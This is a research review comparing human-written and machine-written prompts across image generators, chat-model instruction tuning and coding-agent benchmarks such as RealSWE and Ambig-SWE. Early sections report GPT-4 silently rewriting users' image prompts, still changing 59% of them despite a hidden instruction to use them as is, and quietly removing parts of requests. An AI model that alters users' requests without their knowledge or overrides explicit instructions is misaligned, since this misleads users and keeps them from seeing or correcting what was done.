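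GPT-4's silent rewriting of people's prompts removed 58% of the gain from upgrading from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). People whose prompts were rewritten scored 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group, compared with 0.0164 for people using DALL-E 3 without the default rewriting. The business school MIT Sloan, in *Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models*, greatly overstates the effect by describing performance itself as 58% worse. The rewritten prompts often included details that were not in the target or subtly changed what the person had asked for.

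OpenAI offered no way to turn off prompt rewriting in December 2023, when the experiment took place. For the group without default rewriting, the researchers therefore attached a hidden message to each prompt telling GPT-4 to "just use it AS IS", according to a preprint with the same title (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts in this group. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, the prompts averaged 77 after its changes, compared with 44 in the group with ordinary rewriting.

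The experiment therefore compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, and the loss relative to no rewriting may have been larger. GPT-4 may also have improved some of the DALL-E 2 users' prompts when the researchers replayed them on DALL-E 3, in which case part of the 51% credited to the image model came from rewriting.

A second experiment, in the summer of 2025, had a very different result. Jahani and colleagues asked 1,857 people to design logos from short briefs, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model ranked the logos by comparing them in pairs. About 93% of the gain from upgrading the image model came from the model itself, and about 7% came from changes people made to their prompts. Rewriting prompts with software made no clear difference, with an estimated improvement of 3.2% and an interval from 5.6% worse to 12.1%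 better.

The logo experiment had no target picture, so an invented detail could do little harm. The logo scores are less solid evidence than the similarity scores, because human judges often disagreed about which logo was better and the researchers relied on the language model's preferences. Still, the two experiments together help explain the high benchmark scores. Rewriting is useful when many pictures would satisfy the person, and risky when only a few would. Both experiments used DALL-E 3, and a rewriter from 2026 would probably make fewer clumsy changes, but it would still have no access to details the person imagined and didn't write down.

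### Guessed intentions and hidden changes

A better language model may even be more likely to interfere. *Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that repeatedly improves prompts and pictures, reports that a language model could treat a fantastical request as illogical and "fix" it. The system therefore checks revised prompts against the user's original intention. A rule against adding objects might also help, but it would prevent some additions that improve the Newton poster.

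Hiding the rewriting from users makes a rewriter's wrong guesses harder for them to correct. People learn to write prompts by changing a few words and looking at the result. If someone changes "red bicycle" to "blue bicycle", and the rewriter replaces the brick wall it had added behind the bicycle with a harbour, the user cannot tell which words caused the change. Similarly, if a rewriter quietly removes part of a request for safety reasons, the result looks like a failure of the image generator.

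The image-copying experiment doesn't show how much this interfered with learning, because Jahani and colleagues did not rerun the rewriting group's prompts without the rewriter. The 58% loss could have come from additions that made individual pictures worse, from people learning less over their ten attempts, or from both.

The usual argument for rewriting prompts is that it spares people from learning a special skill. In the copying task, ordinary participants learned to use the newer model within one short session, and the researchers found no clear sign that only the best performers benefited from changing their prompts. But those participants had money at stake and a target to check their results against. Someone who makes two pictures a year has little reason to practise, especially since habits learned on one model may not suit the next. For that person, a rewriter is a sensible default,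 as long as they can see what it did and turn it off.

### Showing the rewrite or asking first

Showing people the rewritten prompt is the easier remedy. OpenAI's software already returned it with each picture, and the researchers in the copying experiment recorded it, so the interface could have displayed it too. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) describes several research tools that go further. PromptCharm refines a prompt automatically and shows which words influenced the picture, while GenTune links parts of the picture to the prompt so that the user can change one of them. A user who sees "dark navy chalkboard" can delete it. However, the user has to read a dense paragraph, and missing details are harder to notice than unwanted ones. There is also no new prompt to show if developers build the rewriter's effect into the text encoder, as Abdulrahman and colleagues did.

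Clarifying questions can bring in information that a rewriter lacks. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a system that asks them with pictures. Someone who wants "an app icon for hiking" might choose between mountains, boots, backpacks and trails. The system picks the questions expected to reduce its uncertainty the most, records the answers in an editable list, and turns the list into a prompt.

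In a study of 128 people working on their own design ideas, half used this system and half wrote prompts by hand. Those who answered the system's questions rated the match between the pictures and their intentions 19.8% higher, and they did not report a significantly different workload. People who seldom used image generators gave the system almost the same ratings as frequent users did. Among those who wrote by hand, frequent users seemed to do somewhat better, but that difference could be due to chance.

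The system asked questions and also wrote the final prompt, while the other group had no such help, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the questions. A third group with an ordinary rewriter would have shown how much the answers contributed. The 64 people using the system answered 676 questions, an average of between ten and eleven each, and some wanted to skip questions or go back. They also added or changed items in the list 156 times, so the choices did not always cover what they wanted. That much effort is reasonable for a company logo but probably excessive for a picture in a message to a friend, where showing the rewrite and offering an undo button would be enough.

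## Chat models trained on human-written or machine-written instructions

Chat models usually receive a person's message as typed, so their training has to prepare them for whatever people send. A developer can tune such a model on human-written or machine-written instructions and have a model write the answers in both cases. In principle, the developer can then change the source of the instructions while keeping almost everything else the same.

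### How developers generate instructions

Many developers generate instructions from seed tasks, as in *Self-Instruct*. Others give a model a persona, a short description of a person such as a public-relations manager who works with influencers, and ask what that person might request. A third method is to give the model a document and ask for a question that a reader could have.

Magpie, a family of instruction sets, needs none of these. Chat software puts a marker before each user's message, and Magpie was made by giving a chat model that marker with nothing after it. The model wrote what normally follows the marker, a user's message, and then answered it.

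Some instruction datasets combine human and machine writing. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes making about 18 million templates from queries that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums. A small model replaced the specifics of each query with slots, presumably leaving much of the human phrasing around them, and another filled the slots from web documents. A model pretrained only on the resulting questions and answers responded better on three benchmarks than one trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary documents.

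### How generated instructions differ from people's

The clearest measurements of how generated questions differ from real ones come from systems that answer questions about a collection of documents, where developers often generate test questions. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), generated questions average 15.7 words, while those from real university students average 6.8. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports similar figures for a Danish system in live use. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. GPT-5.2's imitations averaged 21.5 words, three times the real average, and often had chatty openings.

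Telling a model to be brief brings the average length of its queries close to that of real ones, but doesn't reproduce the variation in length. GPT-3.5 Turbo's keyword queries for the Danish system averaged 6.5 words, compared with 7.0 for real queries. But only 11% of the generated queries had three words or fewer, compared with 27% of the real ones.

Some human requests are long, though. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real conversations with chatbots, average 499 tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when OpenAI trained an early instruction-following model, prompts from its paid contractors averaged 437 tokens and those from its customers averaged 153. A set of "human-written" instructions may therefore differ greatly from what the public types.

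The generated questions for the university were broader than the students', drawing on 165 sources rather than 53, but their proportions did not match the students'. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions and 8% of the generated ones, and the academic calendar category had no generated questions. Generating more questions by the same method did not help.

Generated instructions also tend to be more complete and demanding. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model check instructions against seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and technical accuracy. About 4% of the instructions from their collection of mostly human conversations met all seven, compared with 45% of those they generated. A reasonable request such as "name for a ginger cat?" would fail several of these criteria.

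Instructions that models write from personas are more repetitive than human ones. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of each kind, and both persona sets were less diverse on all five measures it used. File compression, which exploits repetition, shrank the persona sets by factors of 2.84 and 3.20 and the human sets by 2.58 and 2.47. People wrote the human sets for a dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how varied ordinary chat messages are. On a measure of vocabulary that Zhu and colleagues used, their own generated set scored 77.2, between two logs of real chats, WildChat (86.6) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (59.9). Figures for politeness and typing errors are scarcer.

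### Human requests with machine-written answers

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between people and chatbots. For *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took the first message of each conversation, left out conversations flagged as toxic, and removed duplicates. This left 453,889 messages. They replaced the original answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Gemma-2-27B, two open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download).

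They then tuned four small models on these pairs and compared them with models tuned on machine-written instructions, mainly from Magpie. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model tuned | Magpie | Human requests, Llama answers | Human requests, Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
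| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.13 when trained on UltraChat, an older dataset in which models wrote both sides of the conversation. OLMo is the exception in the table, but this version of Magpie includes multi-turn conversations and the human set does not. On the first turn alone, OLMo scored 7.50 when trained on the human requests with Llama answers, and 7.16 when trained on Magpie.

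The sets in the table also differ in size and in which model wrote the answers. Ma and colleagues therefore ran two comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B with the same number of examples and the same answering model. With 49,052 examples, the model trained on human requests scored 6.20 and the one trained on Magpie scored 5.61. With 200,000 examples, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. They conclude that the gap comes solely from the instructions.

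That seems mostly right, but the 49,052 examples were the ones a model rated highest, about one in nine. If Magpie's examples were selected less strictly, some of the gap comes from that difference. The gap is also small compared with the effect of the answers. Training on the same human requests with the best of their original answers, which date from 2023, gave a score of 4.15 instead of 6.82.

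Even if the instructions explain the gap, they differ in more than who wrote them. Visitors to a chatbot website ask about different things from those a model produces when given an empty user turn, and probably in different proportions. MT-Bench can't separate the effect of subject matter from that of wording. Researchers wrote its questions, which average 92 tokens, specifically for the benchmark, so they are not a sample of what people type. If familiarity with tidy wording were the main influence, Magpie should have had the advantage on such a test.

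A further experiment also suggests that subject matter counts for more than wording. Ma and colleagues machine-translated the human messages into Japanese, which probably removed much of the slang and misspelling. All five models they tuned scored higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench after tuning on this set than after tuning on instructions that GPT-4 had written in Japanese. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, scored 5.64 with the translated requests and Gemma answers, and 3.85 with the GPT-4 instructions. This is only weak evidence, because the translated set was about nine times as large and its answers came from a different model.

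Other researchers have also had good results pairing human requests with machine-written answers. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) kept the human requests in WildChat and had more than 50 models answer them. A training mix built from the resulting conversations beat the mix for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 40% as many examples. Since Tülu 3's mix also contains WildChat requests, the result is stronger evidence about choosing good answers than about who should write the questions.

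### Grounding instructions in documents

Zhu and colleagues made a much stronger case for generated instructions. They suspected that earlier sets were narrow because the generating model had no outside material to work from. They started with 29,000 demanding instructions, nearly all from human conversations. For each, they found a related web page and had a model describe a person who might have read it and that person's reason for asking. Using these as examples, the model then took new web pages, described a user and a motive for each, and wrote the instruction that user would give.

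One page about a genetic test for thyroid samples led to a fictional medical researcher who is developing a diagnostic tool. The resulting question is 51 words long and includes an explanation of why current tests fall short, which a real researcher might well have left out.

The final set, SynthQuestions, has a million instructions. Zhu and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on it and tested the resulting model on two benchmarks where GPT-4 judges the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 18.9%, compared with 14.6% for the same model tuned on WildChat. On Arena-Hard, the two models scored 15.4% and 8.7%, respectively.

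This looks like the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found, but WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and answers from older models can worsen the results of training on good requests. The 29,000 seed instructions, whose original answers Zhu and colleagues also discarded, might be a fairer comparison. Tuning on those alone gave 16.8% on AlpacaEval, while a sample of 100,000 from SynthQuestions gave 15.6%. Assuming both figures use the length adjustment, the mostly human set did slightly better with under a third as many examples. However, the seed instructions had all met the seven criteria, unlike the sampled ones.

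Without the documents and imagined users, 100,000 generated instructions scored only 10.6% to 10.9%. Grounding therefore added almost 5 points, although a machine wrote the instructions in both cases. The subject of the instructions seems to matter much more than whether a person phrased them. Much of the improvement came indirectly from people, who wrote many of the web pages.

Arena-Hard consists of real users' prompts, but its creators picked them for being specific and difficult. Zhu and colleagues adapted the same criteria to filter SynthQuestions, which should help a model tuned on that dataset score well on Arena-Hard. A high score is weak evidence of how the model handles a vague or careless message.

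Subject matter is easier to control with search models, which learn from pairs of queries and relevant documents, because a human query and a generated one can be about the same document. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) compares training on 56,000 human queries with training on 56,000 generated ones, for nearly the same passages, and finds that neither is clearly better. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 10,000 documents. Training on queries from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, led to an average score of 42.2 on a collection of search tests, and training on generated queries led to 42.9. Machine-written queries do not appear to do any harm when the documents are the same. However, a search model only has to recognise what a query is about, while a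 chat model must also work out what the person wants done.

### How repeated training loses rare requests

Models now generate instructions for later models, which may generate instructions in turn. Suppose that a kind of request makes up a share $p$ of what a model generates, and that a developer draws $n$ instructions at random. The chance that none of them is of that kind is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

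A set of 50,000 instructions has a 37% chance of missing a request that turns up once in 50,000. A model trained only on a set that lacks the request has no example to learn from and is less likely to generate one, so the next set will probably lack it too. Common requests don't face this risk. Developers increase the risk for rare requests if they set the generator to favour likely text, because this lowers the chance of generating them in every round.

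Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Several earlier studies found that keeping the original human data in the training set limits it, but *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) shows that this may not be enough for models to improve. Luo, Huang and colleagues started with human data, had each of five small models write new problems, used a stronger model to check the answers, and trained each small model again on all the data accumulated so far. They repeated this for five rounds.

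Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 43.5% on four reasoning benchmarks before the experiment and 44.6% after training on the human data alone. Adding five rounds of problems generated in the manner of *Self-Instruct* cancelled part of that gain, leaving the average at 43.9%. The other four models showed the same pattern.

The averages hide uneven changes across skills. Luo and colleagues used a method from educational testing that infers which skills a pupil has mastered from their pattern of right and wrong answers. On school arithmetic problems, training on generated data improved some skills that were already strong, such as answering questions about money, and worsened some that were weak, such as algebra and scheduling. Without guidance, a model mostly writes the kinds of problems it handles well.

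Their remedy, called KITE, steers the generator towards the weak skills. It also makes unlikely words more likely. If the model gives the next token $v$ a probability $q(v)$, and $r(v)$ is the token's rank (1 for the most likely, 2 for the next), KITE samples in proportion to

$$q(v)\,r(v)^{\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to tokens far down the list. Finally, it keeps problems on which the model's own plausible answers disagree to a moderate degree. Problems with no disagreement are usually too easy, and those with a great deal may be beyond the model.

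KITE raised the Llama model's score to 45.2%, higher than training on the human data alone did. Without the focus on weak skills, the model scored 43.2%, slightly below its starting score. These are modest gains on exam problems, and the skills are school subjects, not ways of phrasing a request. KITE could presumably also target wording that the model handles badly, but only if the training set contained enough of it to reveal the failures.

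Using several generating models may also help. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) used perplexity to measure how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers from similar-sized models, and 7.0 on human answers. After tuning on answers from several models, it predicted human text better than after tuning on its own answers alone. Schaffelder and Gatt varied only the answers and kept the human questions, so they did not test whether a mixture of generators would preserve rare requests.

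### Crossing the training data with the test

No published study of chat models appears to have run the full test for a training effect, which involves training some models on human-written requests and others on machine-written ones, then testing all of them on both kinds. Ma and colleagues varied the training but used a single test. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses real conversations as its test and finds an advantage for assistants that practised with a simulated user tuned on human messages, but it has no matching machine-written test.

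*Tülu 3* (2024) makes part of this comparison. Removing WildChat from the training mix lowered most scores a little, and AlpacaEval's most noticeably. Removing the persona-based instructions lowered scores in mathematics, coding and following precise formatting rules, the skills its developers had generated them for. Each kind of data seems to help most on tests that resemble it, although the two kinds cover different tasks.

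An experiment with artificial noise has the right design. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, took about 123,000 instructions, some human-written and some machine-written, and damaged between none and all of them. They deleted minor words such as "the", deleted words at random, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, or added misspellings. They then tested the tuned models on benchmarks with clean instructions and with instructions damaged in the same ways. These are the scores of Qwen-2.5-7B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

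| Training | Clean test instructions | Noisy test instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| Clean instructions | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| Half clean, half noisy | 67.0 | 54.8 |

Tuning on clean instructions left the model's score on the clean test unchanged but lowered its score on the noisy test by 4.3 points. Mixing in noisy instructions recovered nearly all of that loss without lowering the clean score. The gap between the two tests shrank from 16.2 points to 12.2, and since the underlying tasks were the same, the training caused the change. This is good evidence that training on clean instructions can make a model worse at following noisy ones.

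This did not happen in every case. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.5 on the noisy version after clean training and 56.7 after half-noisy training, both slightly better than without tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, noisy training added at most half a point for either model.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, are hard to trust. The Qwen model tuned on clean instructions scored 80.6 with no noise in the test, 12.6 when a quarter of the instructions were noisy, and 44.6 when all of them were. More noise should not raise the score, but across the noisy tests the scores rise roughly in proportion to the share of noisy instructions, as they would if the scoring had counted only those instructions.

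Random errors are also a crude imitation of human mistakes. One of the examples turns "given paragraph" into "givdn paragraphu", and few people type like that. People drop words that the reader can guess, and they misspell some words far more often than others. Logged messages already contain these kinds of mistakes, so a developer with such logs could train on them directly instead of simulating the errors.

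## Coding agents given the requests developers actually write

Coding is a good source of data for researchers who want real messages instead of simulated errors. A public collection now records what developers type to coding agents, which are models that read a software project, edit its files and run commands. Coding also offers a fairly objective measure of success, because a program either passes or fails its tests. Researchers can therefore keep a task the same, reword the request or remove information from it, and count how often the agent still succeeds.

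### Benchmark requests and real ones

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, is made from fault reports on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Each task pairs one report, called an issue, with the project's code from before the repair. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). *UTBoost* (2025) describes the two kinds of test the benchmark then runs, those that failed before the repair and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. An agent's resolution rate is the share of tasks in which its patch passes both kinds.

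The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. To make a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 professional developers look for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500 tasks without these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes a harder successor from Scale AI. People checked every task, and the benchmark's creators added enough context to make sure an agent could solve it. These changes make the scores more trustworthy, but they also remove the vague requests that an agent would meet in ordinary use.

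Developers' requests to coding agents can be very short. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has its own benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the benchmark's tasks as ambiguous and taken from real sessions. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one of them is just a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) and the word "fix".

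Cursor's benchmark is private, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who installed Entire, a tool that logs them. The first release, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions and more than 63,000 prompts. By September the collection had almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts. These developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes Entire. The collection also leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent wrote, so it probably makes agents look more successful than they are.

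In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared these prompts with benchmark tasks. They took the first message of each session in an early version of SWE-chat and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They discarded more than half of these because the developer had not written them. A model had written 542, over a third of the 1,589, nearly all of them plans from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coding agents in real use evidently already receive a lot of machine-written text.

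That left 718 human requests. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the contents of these requests and of 1,229 benchmark tasks into fields. The fields for bug reports were the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, the computing environment, and additional information such as links. The fields for feature requests were the feature, the motivation for it, and additional information.

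In 88% of the real requests, the developer gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with additional information. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. The desired behaviour appeared in 73.5% of the benchmark's bug reports but only 5.4% of the real ones. The motivation appeared in 96.1% of the benchmark's feature requests but only 8.9% of the real ones. In style, 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark tasks were formal.

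The difference in length was smaller. Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks. That average is surprisingly high for requests with so little in them, perhaps because some developers paste in long error messages.

### Changing everything at once

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, an early attempt to measure the effect of these differences, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) of Microsoft used records of how developers talk to a popular chat-based agent to rewrite formal issues as chat-style requests. They did this for SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript tasks of another public benchmark, and a private benchmark of C# tasks. For some models, the public benchmarks overestimated ability by more than 50%. This appears to be a relative figure, so a model that resolves 30 of 100 chat-style requests would resolve more than 45 when given the formal issues.

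On the private benchmark, the overestimate was only about 10% to 16%. One possible reason for the difference is that the models' training data included the public issues, and perhaps their solutions, and the original text helped the models recall them. The comparison can't establish this, because the private tasks also use a different programming language and come from different projects.

A larger problem is that the conversion changed several properties of a request at once. When a 300-word issue becomes "login page crashes on empty password, fix it", the request is shorter and more casual, and it leaves out whether the page should show a warning or ignore the click. If the agent fails, any of these changes could be responsible.

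### The same tasks in realistic form

Kim and colleagues built RealSWE to separate these changes. They looked for benchmark tasks that had every field, so that they could remove any of them. In 101 bug reports only the environment was missing, and they filled it in from the software that came with the task. After quality checks they had 381 task families, each consisting of one task with several versions of the request. Of these, 192 were bug fixes and 189 were feature requests.

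GPT-5.4 assigned each line of the original text to a field without altering it. In a separate step, it rewrote the fields in the style most common among real users, leaving code and error messages unchanged. For the main test, Kim and colleagues used casual requests that stated only the problem or feature, though about a quarter also included additional information, as in SWE-chat. They ran each of seven models three times on both the original and the realistic requests. The scores are average resolution rates in percent.

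| Model | Original | Realistic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

Every model did worse on the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Scores fell by 10% to 16% of their original values, much less than the largest effects that Garg and colleagues reported. They fell more on bug fixes (9.1 points) than on feature requests (3.7 points). Six of the seven models also cost slightly more to run on the realistic requests, which suggests that they searched the code for details the requests had left out.

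The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall drop. Qwen3.7 Plus led MiMo V2.5 Pro by 1.0 point on the original requests and trailed it by 0.5 on the realistic ones. Kim and colleagues found a larger shift of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3) when they counted a task as resolved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. But they seem to have picked this pair because it had changed places. Both models belong to a group of four whose original scores were within 1.7 points of one another, and some pair in a group that close is likely to change places by chance. Price might reasonably matter more to anyone choosing between the two, since MiMo V2.5 Pro cost 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus cost 16.1.

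### One bug report in six versions

One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that turns text files into documentation. Sphinx treated two glossary terms that differed only in capitalization as the same term and reported a duplicate. The least detailed version in RealSWE reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the error message.

A formal issue about this fault might begin "The documentation build fails when a glossary contains two terms that differ only in capitalisation." A casual version with every field could look like this (the sentences after the error message are invented to illustrate the fields):

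> Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing. [error message] "MySQL" and "mysql" should count as two separate terms. To see it, put both in a glossary and build the HTML pages. Python 3.6, Sphinx 3.0. It started this morning.

Kim and colleagues compared the original issues with casual versions that kept all the information, then removed one field at a time, starting from the end. They did this with four of the models. These are the resolution rates for the 192 bug fixes:

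| Version of the request | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiMo V2.5 Pro | MiMo V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original issue | 59.4 | 56.2 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Casual, with all information | 57.8 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Additional information removed ("It started this morning") | 55.9 | 57.1 | 53.3 | 51.6 |
| Environment also removed ("Python 3.6, Sphinx 3.0") | 56.6 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Steps to reproduce also removed ("To see it, put both...") | 56.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 52.8 |
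| Desired behaviour also removed ("...two separate terms") | 48.1 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 45.7 |

The first two rows show the effect of wording alone. Three models did slightly better with the casual version and one did worse, for an average change of 0.0 points. For feature requests, the average change was −1.8 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

Removing the next three fields lowered the score by only 1.8 points in total. An agent can often do without them, since it can inspect the environment itself and write its own script to reproduce the fault. Removing the description of the desired behaviour then lowered the score by another 8.0 points on average, a significant drop for all four models. That is about four fifths of the total decline from the original issue to the barest request.

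In the Sphinx example, an agent that sees only the barest version of the request could make Sphinx treat the terms as different, merge the two entries, or turn the error into a warning. Any of these would remove the error, but the project's developers wanted a particular fix, and the tests check for it.

The size of the effect could depend on the order in which the fields are removed. To check, Kim and colleagues tested the two DeepSeek models, adding the desired behaviour to five different combinations of the other fields. It helped every time, by 6.4 to 10.4 points.

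For feature requests, including the motivation added 3.4 points on average, but DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 7.1 and the other models only about 2 or 3. The smaller benefit makes sense because someone who asks for a feature has already said what the software should do.

These results also make length an unlikely cause of the lower scores. Removing three of a bug report's five fields barely affects the score, whereas removing a sentence or two about the desired behaviour affects it a great deal. Image generators trained on long captions behaved differently, since repeating a short prompt recovered much of the loss. The difference between shortening a description and removing key information matters for new benchmarks such as FrontierCode, whose task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition, its maker, argues in *Introducing FrontierCode* that today's best models need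 far less guidance. Shorter descriptions could make the benchmark more realistic, but how much harder they make the tasks will depend on what information they leave out.

Some of the 8.0 points may be due to the benchmark's design. Each task in SWE-Bench Pro includes a list of requirements specifying the behaviour the tests will check, and Kim and colleagues merged this list into the request before dividing it into fields. Removing the desired behaviour can therefore remove details that an agent couldn't guess and a user wouldn't think to mention. A real developer might have accepted a patch that failed a test of those details.

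### How much this counts against a wording gap

Coding agents did not score clearly lower on casual requests than on polished ones when the casual versions kept all the information, which suggests that they had not become dependent on polish. Their training could easily have made them so. DeepSeek's previous generation, for example, practised coding on prompts that did not come from real user interactions. In this setting, human requests seem to be at a disadvantage almost entirely because they leave out information.

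The test doesn't isolate the effect of machine writing, though, because the author and the style of the requests both changed. People wrote the original GitHub issues, apart from the context added to the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and GPT-5.4 wrote the casual versions. If models perform better on machine-written text and worse on casual text, the two effects could have cancelled out. In a better test, developers would describe the same bugs in their own words, and researchers would check that the descriptions included the same facts.

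GPT-5.4's casual style is also rather tidy. "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing" is grammatical, precise and free of typos. Human judges found the rewritten requests more casual than the originals in 82% of their comparisons, but the originals were formal issues, so a request could be more casual than those and still be fairly formal. The rewriting instructions also protected code and error messages, which may be the most useful part of many bug reports. Requests that depart further from standard English might do more damage, and tests outside coding have found effects of style that this test would miss.

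The average effect across four models is near zero, but small effects are still possible. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of casual wording runs from 8.8 points worse to 3.6 points better. A loss of two or three points would matter to someone who uses an agent all day, and 189 tasks are too few to rule it out. For bug fixes, where the average was 0.0, a large effect is much less likely.

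Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and more capable ones have appeared since. These models are unlikely to be more easily confused by casual wording. They may also be better at working out the desired behaviour from the surrounding code, which would reduce the information gap, but the code doesn't always contain the answer.

Agents in real use could also have more information than those in the experiment. Kim and colleagues used only the first message of each session, but a developer can add missing details in the second. Many projects also have a file of standing instructions for agents, sometimes written by a model, which may supply part of what the message lacks.

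### Asking for what is missing

An agent can also ask the user for missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarised each issue without its important details. The agent received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with instructions to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played that user, and could answer only from the full issue and a few related notes.

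Asking questions improved the results for all six models, by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4, which used the answers most successfully, scored 89% as high as it did with the full issue. Questions would probably help less in practice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the summaries too abstract for an agent to solve the issue from them, and they found that vague issues written by people tend to include more error messages, code and other concrete details. The simulated user was also always available and willing to answer.

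The agents rarely asked questions unless told to. In a further experiment, they received either a full issue or a summary and had to decide whether to ask. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. Telling it that success depended on having all the details reduced this to 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it.

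Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because Qwen 3 Coder tended to follow a fixed routine for SWE-bench problems and sometimes searched the code for facts the user had just given it. That fits the earlier concern about agents trained only on complete requests. The researchers did not vary the training in this experiment, so their explanation remains a guess.

Newer models also struggle with missing requirements on larger projects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. When questions were allowed, the agent could ask a simulated client an unlimited number, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test on 6% of the jobs when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received the complete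 requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

The scores without questions are very low partly because the tests require the program to start in an exact way and produce output in an exact format, so a program can fail over details that a client might not care about. The gap between 49% and 75% is more informative, because it shows how much a fairly recent model fails to find out or use even with unlimited questions and a patient client. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, reached 67% after asking questions. They did not run it with the complete requirements, so it is unclear how many of its failures came from missing information.

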